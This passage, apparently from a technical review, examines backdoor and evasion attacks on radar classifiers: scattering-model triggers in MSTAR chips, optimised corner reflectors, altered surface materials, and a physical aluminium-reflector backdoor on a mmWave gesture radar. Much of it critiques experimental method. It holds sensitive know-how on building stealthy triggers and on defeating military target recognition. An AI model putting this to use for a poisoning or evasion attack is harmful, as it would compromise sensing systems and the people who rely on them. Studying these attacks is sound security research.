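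*A* is the strength of the echo. *x* and *y* give the position in range and cross-range, which affects only the phase. The phase changes with frequency at a rate that depends on *x*, and with the radar's movement along its arc at a rate that depends on *y*. A Fourier transform later converts these two rates into a position in the image.

*L* is the length of the scattering centre and *φ₀* is its orientation. The function sinc(*u*) is sin(*u*)/*u*, which equals 1 at zero and oscillates with shrinking amplitude on both sides. If *L* is zero, this factor is 1 at every angle and the echo appears as a spot. If *L* is greater than zero, the echo appears as a short line and is strongest when *φ* equals *φ₀*, because the object is then broadside to the radar. At MSTAR's centre frequency of 9.6 GHz, the echo of an object one metre long falls to zero when the radar is 0.9° from broadside, and this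 angle is smaller for longer objects.

*γ* describes a gentle change of strength with angle, and Peng and colleagues use it only for scattering centres without length. *α* describes how the strength changes with frequency, which depends on the object's shape. *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* (2025) assigns an *α* of 1 to flat surfaces and 0.5 or 0 to curved ones, depending on the type of curvature.

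For a trihedral, a corner reflector with three plates, *α* is 1. *Multistatic Terahertz ISAC for Object Shape Identification* (2026) gives the standard formula for a trihedral's greatest radar cross-section, 12π*a*⁴/*λ*², where *a* is the edge length and *λ* the wavelength. Radar cross-section measures reflected power, and it grows with the square of the frequency because frequency is inversely proportional to wavelength. A wave's amplitude is proportional to the square root of its power, so the reflected amplitude grows in proportion to the frequency.

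Peng and colleagues list eight shapes that *α* and *L* tell apart:

| Shape | *α* | *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Trihedral (three plates) | 1 | 0 |
| Top hat (upright cylinder on a flat plate) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sphere | 0 | 0 |
| Diffraction at a corner | −1 | 0 |
| Dihedral (two plates) | 1 | above 0 |
| Cylinder | 0.5 | above 0 |
| Edge seen broadside | 0 | above 0 |
| Diffraction at an edge | −0.5 | above 0 |

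These are types of echo rather than designs for objects. Peng and colleagues remark that in the formula a dihedral becomes a trihedral when *L* is zero, but a real dihedral of zero length would not exist as a reflector.

For MSTAR, *α* also has very little effect on the strength of an echo. Peng and colleagues give the radar's bandwidth as 0.59 GHz and the arc covered by one image as 0.051 radians, or about 2.9°. Across that band, an echo with an *α* of 1 is 3% weaker at the lowest frequency than at the centre, and 3% stronger at the highest. The largest *γ* they allow changes the strength by about 5% between the middle of the arc and either end. *α* also shifts the phase by a fixed amount, 90° for a trihedral and zero for a sphere, but a brightness image does not include the phase.

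In an ordinary MSTAR chip, a trihedral, a top hat and a sphere with the same *A* would therefore look almost identical. *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition* (2023) uses the model to break targets into components and notes that this requires complex-valued SAR images. Adding a "trihedral" trigger to a chip that records only brightness gives the network little more than a bright dot with a certain position and strength.

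### From parameters to an image chip

Peng and colleagues first compute the echo at 85 frequencies and 85 angles, which gives samples on a fan-shaped grid. They then resample these onto a rectangular grid, which the Fourier transform requires.

Next, Peng and colleagues apply the radar's weighting, which reduces the values near the edges of the grid. Without it, the image of even a single point would have ripples around it, called sidelobes, the strongest of which would be about 22% as strong as the peak. For MSTAR they use a Taylor window at −35 decibels, which reduces this to about 1.8% but makes the central spot somewhat wider.

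They then pad the grid with zeros to 128 by 128, which makes the pixels finer without adding information. An inverse two-dimensional Fourier transform converts the grid into an image. Each pixel covers about 17 centimetres in range and 20 in cross-range, according to the formulas that Peng and colleagues give. The brightness of each pixel is the magnitude of its complex value. A scattering centre without length appears as a spot with a bright core about two pixels wide and very faint sidelobes along the two axes.

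The chip that receives the spot has brightness values scaled from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues add the spot image to the chip pixel by pixel and cap each sum at 1.

A *BadNets* patch, painted directly onto the pixels, has sharp edges that the radar could not have recorded, so a data inspector could search for them. The computed spot has nearly the same profile as the bright spots already on the vehicle, and it covers several pixels, which helps it survive filtering. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, deletes a single bright pixel completely. Peng and colleagues report that their simulated scatterers withstand noise and filtering better than pixel-level attacks.

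Using a scattering model also reduces the number of values to search when designing a trigger. One scattering centre has seven parameters, whereas the central part of the chip that Peng and colleagues use has 88 by 88 pixels, or 7,744 values that could be set separately. The seven parameters are independent of the radar, because the frequency band, the arc and the weighting enter the calculation separately. The same scattering centre can therefore be recomputed for a radar with different settings, while a patch painted onto the image is tied to one pixel size.

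The scattering model's benefit to a backdoor is less certain. If the trigger is a single spot in a brightness chip, the model mainly contributes the spot's profile, and a slightly blurred dot would have almost the same profile. An experimenter could test this by planting one backdoor with the computed spot and another with a blurred dot of the same width and brightness. Similar results would mean that the network had learned to respond to a bright dot at that position, with no special benefit from the scattering model. The scattering model would matter more for triggers with length, or for several scattering centres close enough together to interfere.

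### Adding the echo to complex data or to brightness alone

The physics is easiest to get wrong in the last step, adding the trigger to the chip. Peng and colleagues add the magnitude of the trigger to the magnitude of the chip. They state in a footnote that adding the images is equivalent to adding the radar signals, because the Fourier transform is linear. This is correct for complex images but not generally for magnitudes, because taking a magnitude is not linear. The sum of the two magnitudes equals the magnitude of the sum only if both echoes arrive with the same phase.

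The error from adding magnitudes depends on how bright the trigger is. If the trigger is ten times as strong as the ground echo in the same cell, the true result is between 9 and 11 times the ground echo. Adding magnitudes always gives 11, which is a tolerable error. If the two are equally strong, adding magnitudes always doubles the brightness, but real echoes with random phases would raise it by only 27% on average and would darken the cell in a third of cases. Adding magnitudes is therefore least accurate for faint triggers, the kind an attacker would use to avoid attention.

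For a backdoor, the shortcut probably inflates the success rate, because the network is trained and tested on triggers that brighten their pixels every time. A real object would produce a less regular spot. MSTAR files include the phase of each pixel, so an experimenter can easily avoid the problem by adding the complex trigger to the complex chip, taking the magnitude, and then scaling the result. Whether F. Zeng and colleagues did this is one of the most important facts about their study, and the term "ASCM-based" could describe either procedure.

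Scaling introduces a second problem, because many researchers divide each chip by its brightest pixel. A real object twice as bright as the brightest part of the vehicle would therefore halve the brightness of everything else in the chip. Peng and colleagues avoid this effect by keeping each scatterer below the maximum and cutting off values above 1. They show that a scatterer placed on a bright part of the target then almost disappears, because those pixels are already close to the limit. They suggest that a coating on the vehicle could produce the small change that remains.

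Someone who put a bright reflector beside a tank could not control how the classifier's software scales the chip. If the software divides by the chip's maximum, the reflector would make the tank dimmer. A network trained on triggers that left the tank's brightness unchanged might respond differently to a real reflector. An experimenter who wants to imitate one should therefore add the echo before scaling.

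### What "physically realizable" means

Researchers use "physically realizable" for quite different levels of evidence. *A Physically Realizable Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Target Recognition Model* uses it for attack images in which an algorithm places scatterers, generated from a scattering model, in the background. The standard there is roughly that a radar could have produced the image. A trigger computed from the attributed scattering centre model can come close to this standard if the attacker adds it to complex-valued data.

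*SAIPAS* distinguishes realistic images from physical attacks. A realistic image looks physically coherent but comes with no method for producing it in the world. A physics-based model makes a physical version easier to develop but does not guarantee that one is possible. The attacks that *SAIPAS* calls physical are also simulated, using only settings that a real object could have. In November 2025, its survey of the field found no attack that had been physically demonstrated against a SAR system.

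In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo physics" for attacks that consider how objects scatter radar waves but don't account for the actual imaging process, and regard such attacks as infeasible in three dimensions. Ye and colleagues are more optimistic about their own simulated scatterers, which they describe as guidance for an adversary who wants to place objects near a target.

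The strictest test of a trigger uses the physical object itself, as researchers have done with photographs. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face recognition models trained with real accessories as triggers, including sunglasses, bandanas, white tape and earrings. The backdoors that used earrings failed, so using a real object does not guarantee that a trigger will work. The radar equivalent would be to image vehicles with and without the trigger from many directions, train on some of the images and test on the others.

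Turning a valid set of parameters into a working object raises several problems, one of which is choosing its size. In a chip scaled to between 0 and 1, *A* does not correspond to any particular radar cross-section. Doubling the edge length of a trihedral multiplies the reflected power by 16 and the echo's amplitude by 4, by the standard formula. Without the chip's original calibration, nobody can tell whether a given *A* requires a small reflector or one too large for the vehicle.

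The parameters also do not identify a unique object. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* derives a target's scattering centres from its geometry, and describes a dihedral by its position, its length and the height of its smaller plate. The formula above has no parameter for height, so its effect has to be included in *A*, and dihedrals of different heights and materials can have the same seven values. Some values may not correspond to any object. Peng and colleagues warn that existing materials and normal structures may be unable to produce a very strong dependence on frequency.

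The parameters are also limited in direction, since one set covers only the 2.9° arc of a single image. Peng and colleagues restrict *φ₀* to the same arc, so a simulated dihedral is never turned more than about 1.5° from the radar's central line of sight. MSTAR, however, shows each vehicle from all directions. If an attacker added the same dihedral to every chip, the chips would depict an object that someone had turned towards the radar for each image. *SAIPAS* criticises earlier physical attacks in general for assuming that the attacker knows the radar's direction and can aim the reflectors perfectly.

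A trihedral tolerates more misalignment, but the formula omits its angular limits. According to *Multistatic Terahertz ISAC for Object Shape Identification*, it reflects strongly only within about 30° of its axis, and assuming full strength at every angle would overstate the echo by orders of magnitude. A trihedral fixed to a vehicle would therefore be bright over only about 60° of heading, a sixth of the full circle. A backdoor that succeeds on 95% of test chips when the simulated reflector always faces the radar could succeed on far fewer when the reflector turns with the vehicle.

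Whether the trigger stays attached to the vehicle depends on how the attacker chooses *x* and *y*. In every chip, the vertical axis is range and the horizontal axis is cross-range. If the trigger is always 15 pixels (about three metres) to the right of the centre, it is beside the vehicle when the vehicle faces up the image, but in front of it when the vehicle faces right. If the chips show the vehicle at every heading, the attacker therefore has to recalculate *x* and *y* for each heading to simulate an attached object. *SAIPAS* does this by estimating a box around the target in each image and using the vehicle itself as the reference. In a backdoor study, a short description of how the trigger's coordinates change would show whether the trigger could be bolted to a tank.

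The radar must also be able to illuminate the trigger's position. Peng and colleagues start their search at points on the target and in its shadow, since those regions contain most of the information about the target's structure. But radar pulses do not reach the ground in the shadow, so an object placed there would return no echo unless it were tall enough to rise above the shadow. A formula that only adds a bright spot to the shadow does not account for this.

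Whether these triggers are "stealthy" is also open to question. An analyst may find it hard to distinguish a computed spot from part of the vehicle, and *SAIPAS* points out that attackers have less need for visual subtlety because SAR images are hard for people to interpret. But the object producing the spot would still be visible to anyone near the vehicle.

These gaps matter mostly when an attacker edits the training files but later relies on a real object to activate the backdoor. An attacker who also edits the images used after training needs no physical object, so the scattering model serves mainly to disguise the trigger.

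### Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model

Simulated scatterers resemble the features of real vehicles and can fool an unpoisoned network. Peng and colleagues found that a single simulated scatterer, optimised separately for each chip, made eight unpoisoned networks misclassify 53.7% of chips on average. A backdoor trigger should fool unpoisoned networks less often, because it is normally the same on every chip and succeeds only if the network outputs the attacker's chosen label.

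The trigger could still fool unpoisoned networks more often than chance. Peng and colleagues describe earlier findings that, on MSTAR, different attacks on different networks tend to produce the same few wrong classes. If the target label is one of those classes, an unpoisoned network may already assign many triggered chips to it. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the attack with each of the ten classes as the target label and reporting, beside each result, how often an unpoisoned network assigns triggered chips to that class. Any success rate for F. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor needs the same comparison.

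Because the trigger resembles real vehicle features, the backdoor can also activate by accident. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) examines this for photographs, where an ordinary object that looks like the trigger can activate the backdoor. In a radar image, the lookalike may be part of the vehicle itself. A corner between a deck and a turret can produce almost the same spot as a simulated trihedral, and at some headings that spot may lie exactly where the network has learned to detect the trigger.

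Classifiers built around scattering centres might be more vulnerable to this confusion. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) groups attributed scattering centres into clusters and uses them as a physical description of the target, so that people can follow how the classifier reaches a decision. A simulated trigger would fit this description as easily as a real part of the vehicle. But an analyst who can see which components led to a decision might notice that a tank's label depends on a single spot beside its hull.

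Accidental activation would lower clean accuracy, but perhaps too little to be noticed. If the backdoor wrongly assigned 20 clean chips from other classes to the target label, accuracy on the smaller MSTAR test set would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. The number of clean chips that each network wrongly assigns to the target label is more useful. A rise from 5 in the unpoisoned network to 25 in the poisoned one would suggest that some vehicles already have features similar to the trigger.

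## Simulated reflectors and surface materials that fool unpoisoned classifiers

Most evidence on how added objects or altered surfaces affect SAR classifiers comes from evasion studies, where the training data is not poisoned. Their results are relevant to backdoors because they show how an unpoisoned network reacts to objects that could serve as triggers.

Evasion researchers usually report a fooling rate:

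*fooling rate = attacked chips that the classifier now gets wrong ÷ all attacked chips that it got right beforehand*

The figure includes misclassifications into any wrong class, so it is not comparable with a backdoor's attack success rate, although several evasion studies also use the term "success rate".

### Scatterers added to measured images

Peng and colleagues' 2022 method, "Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack" (SMGAA), adds the computed echoes of one to three scattering centres to an MSTAR chip and adjusts their parameters until the network's classification changes. The search follows the network's gradients, which indicate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. With gradients alone, the search often gets stuck where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere, so SMGAA starts from 100 random candidates, varies its step size at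 random and accepts some steps that make the result worse.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 chips that all eight of their networks had classified correctly. The average fooling rate was 53.7% with one scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. The rate also depended heavily on the network, with a single scatterer fooling MobileNetV2 on 39.5% of chips and AlexNet on 67.3%.

These rates are for an attacker who can inspect the network and compute new scatterers for every chip. When Peng and colleagues computed three scatterers on one network and tried them on another, the average fooling rate fell from 87.2% to 25.7%. An attacker also could not rearrange real objects for each image, because the attacker does not control when or from where the radar takes it.

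A median filter reduced the fooling rate of the one-scatterer attack only from 53.7% to 40.1%, but it reduced the rate of Sparse-RS, an attack that changes a limited number of pixels, from 55.9% to 0.1%.

Peng and colleagues also altered finished scatterers one property at a time. Changing how the echo varied with frequency made no difference, as expected given the MSTAR radar's narrow band. Making the scatterer much brighter or much fainter lowered the fooling rate, and so did moving it, especially in range. The network's weakness is therefore to a particular brightness at a particular place in a particular chip.

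In a smaller test on 100 chips, the average fooling rate was 45.6% when the search for one scatterer began on the vehicle or in its shadow, and 20.9% when it began in the background clutter. Raising the limit on the scatterer's brightness by 1.5 decibels increased the fooling rate from 45.6% to 79.3%. Part of the increase may come from rescaling, which darkens the rest of the chip. If so, preprocessing causes some of the errors attributed to the reflector, and backdoor experiments need to scale the chips identically for the poisoned and unpoisoned networks.

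The On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same scattering model but keeps every scatterer on the vehicle and out of its shadow. They gave three reasons: an object in the shadow would hardly show up, the shadow moves when the radar looks from another direction, and an object fixed to the vehicle travels with it.

To enforce the limit, Ye and colleagues added a score to the search. The score is constant across the vehicle and drops steeply outside it, so the search pulls back any scatterer that drifts off but can freely move one on the vehicle to wherever it best fools the classifier. They tested OTSA on nine classifiers with 100 chips, plotted the success rates as bar charts and described the improvement over SMGAA as significant.

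That comparison favours OTSA because Ye and colleagues deleted every scatterer that lay off the vehicle before scoring either attack, and SMGAA does not restrict its scatterers to the vehicle. In their illustrated example, SMGAA's scatterers were in the shadow. The result shows that an attack can work with scatterers only on the vehicle, but gives little indication of how much this limit reduces its effectiveness. With only 100 chips, a measured rate of 50% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Ye and colleagues considered only stationary vehicles seen from fixed directions, and presented the on-vehicle limit as a step towards attacks that work from any direction.

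The 2026 paper *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* also applies tighter physical limits. Its method searches over the positions and strengths of scattering centres within the vehicle's outline and keeps their strengths within the range that a SAR system can record. It then simulates the radar echoes to check whether the changes survive the imaging process. The average success rate was 35.81% across ten classification models, some convolutional and some transformer-based. This is lower than the 53.7% that Peng and colleagues obtained with one scatterer, but the two experiments used different networks and limits, so the gap does not show how much realism lowers the success rate.

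### Altered surfaces

An attacker could also change how strongly a surface reflects. Researchers usually study this with RaySAR, an open-source simulator that follows rays from the radar to a three-dimensional computer model and back. RaySAR uses simple formulas from optics in place of a full calculation of the electromagnetic field. Cui and colleagues give the two main ones:

*mirror-like echo = F_s · (N·H)^(1/F_r)*

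*diffuse echo = F_d · I · (N·L)^F_b*

The reflection coefficient *F_s* sets how much energy the surface reflects like a mirror, and the scattering coefficient *F_d* sets how much it scatters in all directions. *F_r* is the roughness, *F_b* a brightness factor and *I* the strength of the incoming signal. *N* is the direction the surface faces, *L* points towards the radar, and *H* lies halfway between the incoming and outgoing rays. For a ray that bounces once and returns to the radar, N·H is the cosine of the angle by which the surface is turned away from the radar.

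Roughness controls how quickly the mirror-like echo fades as a surface turns away from the radar. A plate turned 20° from the radar returns 0.2% of its face-on echo at a roughness of 0.01 and 54% at a roughness of 0.1. In this formula, roughness doesn't change the face-on echo, but roughening a real plate would weaken it by spreading the same energy over more directions. A simulated change in roughness can therefore make an object brighter overall than any real roughening could.

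In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024) added a corner reflector to a simulation of a T-72 tank, then changed the reflector's reflection coefficient, scattering coefficient and surface roughness. The table gives the classifier's average scores for the correct class and for the BMP2, an infantry fighting vehicle.

| Condition | T-72 score | BMP2 score | Images misclassified |
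|---|---|---|---|
| No reflector | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0% |
| Corner reflector added | 0.852 | 0.148 | 12.2% |
| Reflector's reflection coefficient changed | 0.727 | 0.273 | 15.6% |
| Reflector's scattering coefficient changed | 0.263 | 0.736 | 72.2% |
| Reflector's surface roughness changed | 0.165 | 0.833 | 85.6% |

The last two percentages reflect changes to the reflector's surface, not a coating on the tank. Changing the reflection coefficient alters how much of the pulse the plates return in the mirror direction, changing the scattering coefficient alters how much they spread around, and changing the roughness makes their finish coarser or finer. The ranking applies only to the particular changes that Ruan and colleagues made, since a small change in roughness could easily have less effect than a large change in the reflection coefficient.

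The two scores sum to almost exactly 1 in every row, so nearly all the confidence that the T-72 lost went to the BMP2. If a backdoor researcher chose "BMP2" as the target label and used the reflector from the last row as the trigger, an unpoisoned network would already assign most T-72 images to that label.

Cui and colleagues changed the surface of the whole vehicle. A computer model of a vehicle consists of thousands of small flat faces, and their method, SAR-AE-SFP, adjusts the reflection and scattering coefficients of these faces towards those of the surrounding ground, so that the vehicle stands out less. They tested six vehicles, using 36 simulated images of each, taken every 10° around the vehicle.

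With ResNet50 as the classifier, the attack caused errors on every image of the BRDM-2, a scout car, and on 83.3% of the T72 images. It caused errors on only 19.4% of the images of the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, and on none of the BTR-60, an armoured personnel carrier. Cui and colleagues suggest that the attack failed on the BTR-60 because its outline and texture differ too much from those of the other vehicles. The error rate for the T72 also varied by network, from 16.7% for a vision transformer to 100% for DenseNet121.

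The success rate also depended on the viewing angle. When Cui and colleagues kept the altered T72 surface fixed and rendered the tank at every degree of azimuth, the average success rate over ten networks was 84.17% for angles from 0° to 59° and 48.00% for angles from 120° to 179°. They attribute the difference to the position of the virtual camera. The difference appeared even though the simulator did not include a real radar's errors.

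*SAR-PATT* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports higher figures but describes them in a way that is easy to misunderstand, because its "digital world" and "physical world" are both computer simulations. The digital attack changes the strengths of individual echo points that RaySAR has computed, before RaySAR assembles them into an image. The physical attack searches for scattering coefficients on the faces of the vehicle model that would reproduce the altered strengths, then runs RaySAR again. The paper mentions absorbing materials and reflectors as possible ways to do the same to a real vehicle, but its experiments used no real vehicle or radar.

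Their abstract gives average fooling rates of up to 99.02% in the digital world and 97.87% in the physical world. Both figures are for one simulated car, averaged over six networks. For a simulated jeep, the averages were 77.14% and 67.02%.

Luo and colleagues link these differences to the computer models of the vehicles. The car model has the most faces, all small, so the method can reproduce the desired pattern closely. The jeep model has the fewest. Each face can have only one scattering coefficient, so when several echo points fall on the same face, the method matches the point that changed most. A real jeep isn't made up of these faces, so part of the result depends on how finely the model was divided.

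Luo and colleagues added simulated images of the car, the jeep and a van to ten classes of measured MSTAR images. A network trained on this mix can partly recognise the three new classes because their images look simulated, without learning much about the vehicles, so it may be easier or harder to fool than a network that had to tell real cars from real tanks. The algorithm also computes the surface changes for one camera position at a time, and Luo and colleagues leave the design of a surface that works from many views to future research.

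Cui, Luo, Cao and Haifeng Li co-wrote the survey, SAR-AE-SFP and *SAR-PATT*, so the three papers do not independently confirm that altered surfaces fool SAR classifiers. At least two of them also depend on RaySAR's approximations.

### One arrangement for all viewing angles

A reflector attack usually assumes that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle, because researchers optimise the added scatterers and measure success on the same MSTAR chip. Each chip shows a vehicle from one recorded direction, so the attack never has to work from any other. This shortcut is easier to take because the scattering formula omits a reflector's angular limits.

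Lemeire, Law and colleagues dropped this assumption in *SAIPAS*. For each vehicle, they used a genetic algorithm to search for the single arrangement of trihedral reflectors that most raised the classifier's average error. They scored each arrangement on images from all around the vehicle, at the depression angles between 15° and 45° available in MSTAR. A trihedral gives a strong echo over roughly a quarter of the circle, so with four facing in different directions, at least one is always visible.

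For each candidate, Lemeire and colleagues used the size and orientation of the reflector's plates to calculate its echo. They added up the contributions from fifteen paths the wave can take: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. They then passed the echo through a simulated radar receiver and the usual image-forming steps. The reflector in the image therefore brightens and fades as the viewing angle changes.

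The main tests used AConvNet, a network designed for SAR images that classified 99.6% of unaltered test chips correctly.

| Reflectors and what the attacker knows | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four, optimised, direction unknown | 69.1% |
| Four, placed at random, direction unknown | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised, direction unknown | 40.7% |
| Eight, optimised, direction unknown | 82.2% |
| One, optimised, direction known to within 45° | 47.3% |
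| One, optimised, direction known exactly | up to 99.2% |

The last row makes the same assumption as the earlier studies and, like them, tests on the same image that guided the search. Not knowing the direction is a greater handicap than the 30-point gap between 99.2% and 69.1% suggests, because the attacker in the first row has four reflectors and the attacker in the last row has one.

The random arrangements produced a bright spot from every direction, just as the optimised ones did, but fooled the network in only 7.4% of cases. Lemeire and colleagues conclude that the attack works by exploiting weaknesses in the network, not merely by adding a conspicuous object. Ruan and colleagues similarly found, using a different simulation, that an ordinary corner reflector caused errors in 12.2% of cases. When Cui and colleagues changed surfaces at random, ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 100% for five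 of the six vehicles. Unpoisoned networks seem to tolerate most changes to a scene unless someone has optimised the change to fool them.

The attack did not require full knowledge of the classifier. The arrangements optimised against AConvNet fooled AlexNet in 76.9% of cases, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool, as it had been with a single scatterer in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

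Several simplifications probably make the figures too high. Lemeire and colleagues did not model shadowing, so a reflector on the far side of a tank still appears in the image even when the hull would block the radar's view of it. They also ignored waves that bounce between the reflector and the hull, and assumed every reflector sits exactly where the search put it. The search did not check whether an object could be mounted there without obstructing a moving part or a sensor. If the vehicle moves relative to its reflectors, someone has to realign them.

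Lemeire and colleagues also had to assume the reflectors' brightness, because MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale. They set the brightness of a single reflector squarely facing the radar to half that of the average vehicle's brightest point. Fooling rates depend on brightness, so the 69.1% figure may not hold for real reflectors of the stated size.

### Physical demonstrations

The October 2026 revision of *SAIPAS* still reports no physical demonstration of such an attack against a SAR system. Lemeire and colleagues add that the literature contains no validated test of the whole chain, from objects on the ground to a radar in flight and a classifier.

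Lemeire and colleagues' model of a trihedral's echo builds on a 1995 method whose predictions agreed closely with measurements of real reflectors. The main uncertainty is what the vehicle's hull hides, how the echoes of the reflector and vehicle combine, and how flight errors and clutter change the image. Errors in simulating these effects can make the classifier's input wrong even when the reflector itself is modeled accurately.

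The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that such attacks would fail. Flying a radar over vehicles with reflectors costs far more than editing MSTAR chips, and a military organisation that had done it might not publish the result. But without a demonstration, every fooling rate above measures a network's response to computed images. Lemeire and colleagues declined to rank their attack against earlier ones because each team sets its own rules for what an object can do, and looser rules make a high fooling rate easy to obtain.

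### What carries over to backdoors

Randomly placed reflectors, at 7.4%, are poor for evasion. They are still a useful starting point for a backdoor, because they would rarely fool an unpoisoned network and a poisoner can teach a network to respond to an ordinary object. The optimised arrangement might already make the unpoisoned network wrong 69.1% of the time, so the experimenter would have to check how many of those errors happened to match the target label.

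Training on poisoned data could also allow a weaker scatterer to work. Peng and colleagues found that a scatterer needs a certain brightness to fool an unpoisoned network, since it has to outweigh the vehicle's own bright spots. In a poisoned training set, even a faint spot can be the most reliable clue to the label, and the network may learn to weight it heavily. None of these evasion studies tested this possibility.

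A poisoner may also need to know less about the classifier. The scatterers that Peng and colleagues computed for one network often failed on another because the networks had different weaknesses. A poisoned dataset can create the same weakness in any network trained on it, so a data supplier could carry out the attack without ever seeing the customer's model.

Altered surfaces look less promising as triggers than separate objects. A backdoor trigger should look much the same on every vehicle so that the network can learn it as one pattern. The surface changes in SAR-AE-SFP affected the BRDM-2 and the BTR-60 completely differently, and their main visible effect was to dim the vehicle. Vehicles also become dimmer when they turn away from the radar, so a network trained to associate dimness with the target label might also give that label to clean images of dim vehicles.

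One defence against evasion might also weaken a backdoor. Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet on chips to which they had added harmful scatterers while keeping the correct labels. Its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 80.8% against one scatterer and from 8.1% to 46.3% against three, while its accuracy on clean chips fell only from 98.1% to 97.4%. Training it in the same way against small pixel changes left accuracy against one scatterer at 39.3%. In a poisoned dataset, adding bright spots to chips with every label would make a bright spot a less reliable sign of the target label. The benefit would probably depend on how closely the added scatterers resembled the trigger, which the defender does not know.

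Poisoning cannot make the object's echo repeatable. The four reflectors in *SAIPAS* provide a bright spot from every direction, but the spot moves to another part of the vehicle as one reflector's echo fades and the next one's strengthens. The network might therefore treat them as four separate triggers. At a 5% poisoning rate, the 137 altered MSTAR chips would include only about 34 for each reflector, and the brightness of each spot would vary within its group. Simulated echoes cannot show whether a real object is consistent enough for a network to learn from so few examples, so one backdoor study measured a reflector with real radar hardware.

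## A reflector backdoor measured on real radar hardware

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) backdoored the classifier of a small indoor radar that recognises hand movements. The classifier mistook one movement for another when the person wore a piece of sheet aluminium about the size of a smartphone. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE International Conference on Distributed Computing Systems, and the researchers describe the attack as the first of its kind on such a system.

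Because the aluminium reflector transmits nothing, an attacker using it needs neither precise knowledge of the radar's settings nor a way to synchronise with it. Attackers who transmit false echoes have often needed one or the other, according to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025). The survey also lists an object made of metal foil and stickers, 0.3 to 1 metre across, that researchers used to hide targets from the sensors of self-driving cars.

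### The radar and the attacker

The radar board operates between 76 and 81 GHz, at a wavelength of about four millimetres. Its 12 transmitting and 16 receiving antennas act like a horizontal row of 86, according to Texas Instruments' *AWRx Cascaded Radar RF Evaluation Module (MMWCAS-RF-EVM)* (2019). The software turns each hand movement into 32 heatmaps of echo strength by distance and angle, and removes clutter from them. One network extracts features from each heatmap. A second network, designed for sequences, combines these features and chooses among six labels: push, pull, left swipe, right swipe, clockwise turn and anticlockwise turn.

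Three people performed the movements for the clean data in a dormitory hallway. They repeated each one 40 times at each of 12 positions, between 0.8 and 2 metres from the radar and up to 30° to either side, which gave 8,640 recordings. The unpoisoned network classified 99.42% of the test recordings correctly.

Bi and colleagues assume that the radar's operator cannot record enough data alone and accepts outside contributions, and that the attacker is one of the contributors. The attacker cannot access the operator's computers or the training process, but knows the type of network and can train a copy on clean data. Contributors also label their recordings, so the attacker can mislabel them, which makes this a dirty-label attack.

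### Making the poisoned recordings

The attacker first uses a method called SHAP to find which frames matter most to the copied network. SHAP compares the network's output with and without a given frame, for many combinations of the other frames, and averages the differences. A frame that usually changes the output a lot gets a high value.

A simulator then predicts how placing the reflector at different points on a computer model of the moving body would alter the echoes. The search favours points where the reflector changes the network's extracted features greatly but the heatmap only slightly, much as *CMo-IABA* balances success against L2 distance. It selects one compromise position for the whole movement, since nobody can move a reflector between frames.

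Bi and colleagues used the simulation only to guide these choices and made the poison from real radar echoes. They recorded a person wearing the reflector, spliced the chosen frames into ordinary recordings and gave those recordings the target label. For each attacked movement, they made nine recordings at each of the 12 positions. They took frames for poisoning from one of the nine and used the other eight for testing, which gave 12 recordings for poisoning and 96 for testing.

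The main experiments altered eight frames per poisoned recording at an "injection rate" of 0.4, but the paper does not specify what the 0.4 is a share of. Excluding the test recordings, the clean data contains 6,912 recordings, of which 1,152 are pushes. Forty per cent of the whole set would be 2,765 recordings, more than twice the number of pushes. If the rate refers only to the attacked movement, the attacker altered about 461 pushes, or 6.7% of the 6,912 recordings. Even then, one contributor would have supplied 40% of the pushes, which is hard to reconcile with a threat model in which the attacker provides a small portion of the data.

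### What the radar measured

The figures below are averages over 30 training runs. They are approximate because they were read from graphs. Each attack success rate covers only one true movement, not every class other than the target.

| True movement and target label | Attack success rate | Any wrong label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, labelled pull | over 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Left swipe, labelled right swipe | over 80% | 90% | 90% |
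| Push, labelled right swipe | over 60% | 85% | over 90% |
| Push, labelled anticlockwise turn | over 70% | 90% | over 90% |

The attack worked better when the two movements followed similar paths. Success also rose quickly with the injection rate and the number of altered frames.

Poisoning raised the network's errors on clean recordings from about 6 in 1,000 (99.42% accuracy) to between 50 and 100 in 1,000. Bi and colleagues call the attack highly stealthy because clean accuracy stayed at 90% or more, but an operator who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice the drop.

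The paper does not report how the unpoisoned network responds to the same triggered recordings. When the target was a right swipe, the poisoned network gave up to a quarter of the triggered pushes a wrong label that the attacker had not chosen. Some of those errors may come from the reflector disturbing the heatmap or from the change of room.

The clean training data came from the hallway, while the attacks deliberately took place in a classroom with tables, chairs and televisions to show that the backdoor works in unfamiliar surroundings. But the frames used for poisoning appear to come from the same classroom sessions as the test recordings. The network could therefore have learned traces of the classroom, or of the experimenter's way of moving, along with the reflector. Removing clutter reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the backdoored network still correctly labelled classroom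 pushes made without the reflector, that would rule out this explanation.

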